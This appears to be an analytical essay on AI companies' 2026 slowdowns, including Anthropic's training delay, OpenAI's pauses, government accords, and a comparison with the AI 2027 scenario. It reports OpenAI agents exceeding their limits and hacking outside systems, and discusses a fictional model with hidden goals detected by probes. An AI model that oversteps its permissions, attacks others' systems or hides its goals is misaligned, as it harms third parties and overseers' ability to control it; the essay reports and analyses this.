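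Anthropic's 14-day waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei calls the waiting period a small first step toward a speed limit. It is less than a quarter of the 60 days he wants the law to require at first.

Reassigning staff may matter more than any of these delays. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. This takes people away from capabilities research for much longer than six weeks, and it helps with the problem the delay is meant to allow time to solve.

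### How other companies responded

By late September the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. OpenAI made more detailed proposals in November. First, Pachocki proposed common limits based partly on perplexity. Then, on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still consider it imperative to build smarter AI, but they argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

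OpenAI's proposal sets a shared ceiling on capability that companies can't pass until their safeguards are good enough. Amodei's waiting period limits how fast companies advance but never forces them to stop. The ceiling is closer to what governments do in *AI 2040*, and it could cause a much longer delay. It also depends on every competitor accepting it, whereas Anthropic could start a 14-day wait by itself.

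Leaders at other companies have gone less far in public. Senior researchers at Google and Meta signed the July statement. One of them, Stephanie Chan of Google, wrote that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has publicly supported having the ability to slow down. Six companies, including Google, Meta and Musk's xAI, signed a White House safety accord in September, but it does not commit them to slowing down.

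### What governments did

President Trump hosted the signing of that accord on September 29. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement under which the companies police themselves, with outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the agreement "morally binding," and it mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

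A few days earlier, Trump had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that people who wanted to stop its progress did so because it was far ahead of China. He had just met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), an article from a think tank that supports Trump, reports that the two had already discussed possible guardrails in May. The White House has also taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents. China's government has therefore agreed to talk about accidents, which could build some trust, but neither country has agreed to slow down.

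Congress may be more willing. AI was a major issue in the November midterm elections, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has called regulating it a top priority. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three main proposals, none of which is law. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so they would begin in July 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. Trump would also have to sign it, unless two thirds of both houses voted to override his veto.

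British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on November 30 for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. These measures would make a slowdown easier to organize later, but they wouldn't limit how fast AI is developed.

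### Too convenient or too small

Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the debut as the largest on record, with proceeds of $81 billion. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which seems at odds with Amodei's description of the delays as costly. Investors may have decided that a six-week delay hardly mattered, or that a more careful company was a safer investment. The second explanation would support Amodei's theory that market forces can reward safety and push competitors to copy it, but one morning's share price isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

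A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was safety-washing, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would probably expose a fake pause, and a third that Anthropic would lose trust for very little gain. These replies make an outright lie unlikely, but they are weaker arguments against a real delay that came at a convenient time, because a whistleblower would have nothing to expose. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to settle this by comparing the delay with the company's earlier plans.

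Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If its leaders think things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a competitor does, then stopping would leave the work to a company they consider more dangerous. The reasoning is valid, but every company can use it. If the leaders of each company trust themselves more than the others, they will all continue, including those who are wrong about themselves. This is a good reason to have outsiders judge the companies' safety instead of relying on each company's opinion of its own.

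Other critics accept that Anthropic is sincere but think it is doing far too little. Lifland welcomes the waiting period and supports the requirements for risk assessments, testing and evaluators, but he thinks they fall far short of the immediate pause and the deal with China that he recommends. Mowshowitz objects to the whole strategy. A company at the front of the race can lead competitors to adopt better safety practices, but it also makes them go faster, and he thinks even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate. On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on AI improving itself.

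Amodei replies that a pause isn't feasible and that even modest steps can spread through the industry. The second claim has some support, since the White House accord recommended outside evaluators soon after Anthropic had committed to them. But competitors lose little by accepting evaluators. They would lose much more from a long waiting period, and nothing in 2026 shows that companies would copy one voluntarily.

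### The fictional vote and the real decisions

| | *AI 2027*, October 2027 | OpenAI, September 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Leaked memo about Agent-4 | Agents and a research model exceeding their limits | No specific incident |
| Who decided | Ten company leaders and officials | The company | The company |
| Evidence | Circumstantial signs of hidden goals | Observed behavior | Concern about the next generation |
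| Closest rival | DeepCent, two months behind | American companies, at most a few months apart | American companies, at most a few months apart |
| Decision | Shelve the best model or keep using it | Stop training until safeguards improve | Delay one pretraining run |
| Length | About three months to recover | 11 days | At least six weeks |

*AI 2027* was right that warning signs would appear while companies were using AI to speed up their own research, and that the people in charge would disagree about what the signs meant. On September 29, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In the scenario, a leak to the Times forces the fictional AI company to reconsider. OpenAI had already stopped training when the September 29 report came out, and if Radar Digital's date is correct,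 it resumed two days later.

The real trigger was more public than the fictional one. Agent-4's developers have to use probes and statistical tests to look for signs of misalignment, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked other people's computers. Veld's variant comes closer, because an accident with a commercial model alarms the public months before the main decision. Real employees also raised their concerns more publicly. In *AI 2027* somebody has to leak the safety team's memo, but in July 2026 more than a thousand employees and several of their bosses signed a warning by name.

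The uncertainty in 2026 was also different. The fictional committee doesn't know whether Agent-4 is misaligned, and a few dozen extra researchers find out within weeks. Nobody seriously disputes what OpenAI's agents did, but people disagree about whether a more capable system would do something much worse, and how soon. Amodei thinks it could happen within a year, while Trump thinks such fears are overblown. Investigating the old incident further won't settle that disagreement, so a real committee could have excellent evidence of what happened and still be as divided as the fictional one.

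The government has a larger role in the scenario than it has had so far. By October 2027 in the story, the White House has put officials on a committee with authority over the company's best model. In 2026 the companies' own managers made every decision to stop or restart, and the president preferred to leave it to them. The government still has time to become more involved before October 2027. Events have also followed a different order from the one in *AI 2040*, which puts the deal with China before serious rules at home. The two presidents have started talking about AI safety sooner than in that story, but so far companies and members of Congress have done more about the speed of AI development than the talks have.

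In *AI 2027*, the committee worries mostly about China. For a real company deciding alone, the closest rival is probably another American company, as in Veld's variant. This makes a unilateral delay riskier for the company but less worrying for the country, because if Anthropic loses six weeks, another American company can take the lead.

The 2026 decisions differ from the scenario most in the options available. OpenBrain's committee chooses between keeping its best model and shelving it, while real companies had many smaller choices, such as delaying a training run, holding back a release or moving staff. None of them publicly discarded its best model and rebuilt it in a more readable form, which is the step that helps in the slowdown ending. Together, the 2026 measures look most like the compromise that OpenBrain's CEO suggests, which is to do more safety work at almost full speed. *AI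 2027* treats that compromise as a way of racing. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which made the same kind of decision as the fictional committee when it restricted internal use of a frontier model, though without any public drama.

Such compromises are easier now than they would be in the story because AI does less of the research. At the 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues infer for Anthropic, a company that gave up all AI help would lose about 41% of its research speed. OpenBrain loses 71% just by replacing Agent-4 with Safer-1, because its multiplier falls from 70 to 20. As AI takes over more of the work, restricting the best model will slow research more, and small measures may no longer help. A yes-or-no vote may therefore fit a later stage of AI development better than 2026.

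Depicting a decision as a single vote is still misleading about how long it lasts. OpenAI stopped twice in three months and expects to stop again, and each time somebody has to decide when it is safe to restart. *AI 2027* includes one such decision in its slowdown ending, when some of the staff beg for more time to check Safer-4 and don't get it. Anthropic faces a milder version in January, when its competitors will have had six more weeks to catch up. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress on safety and security.
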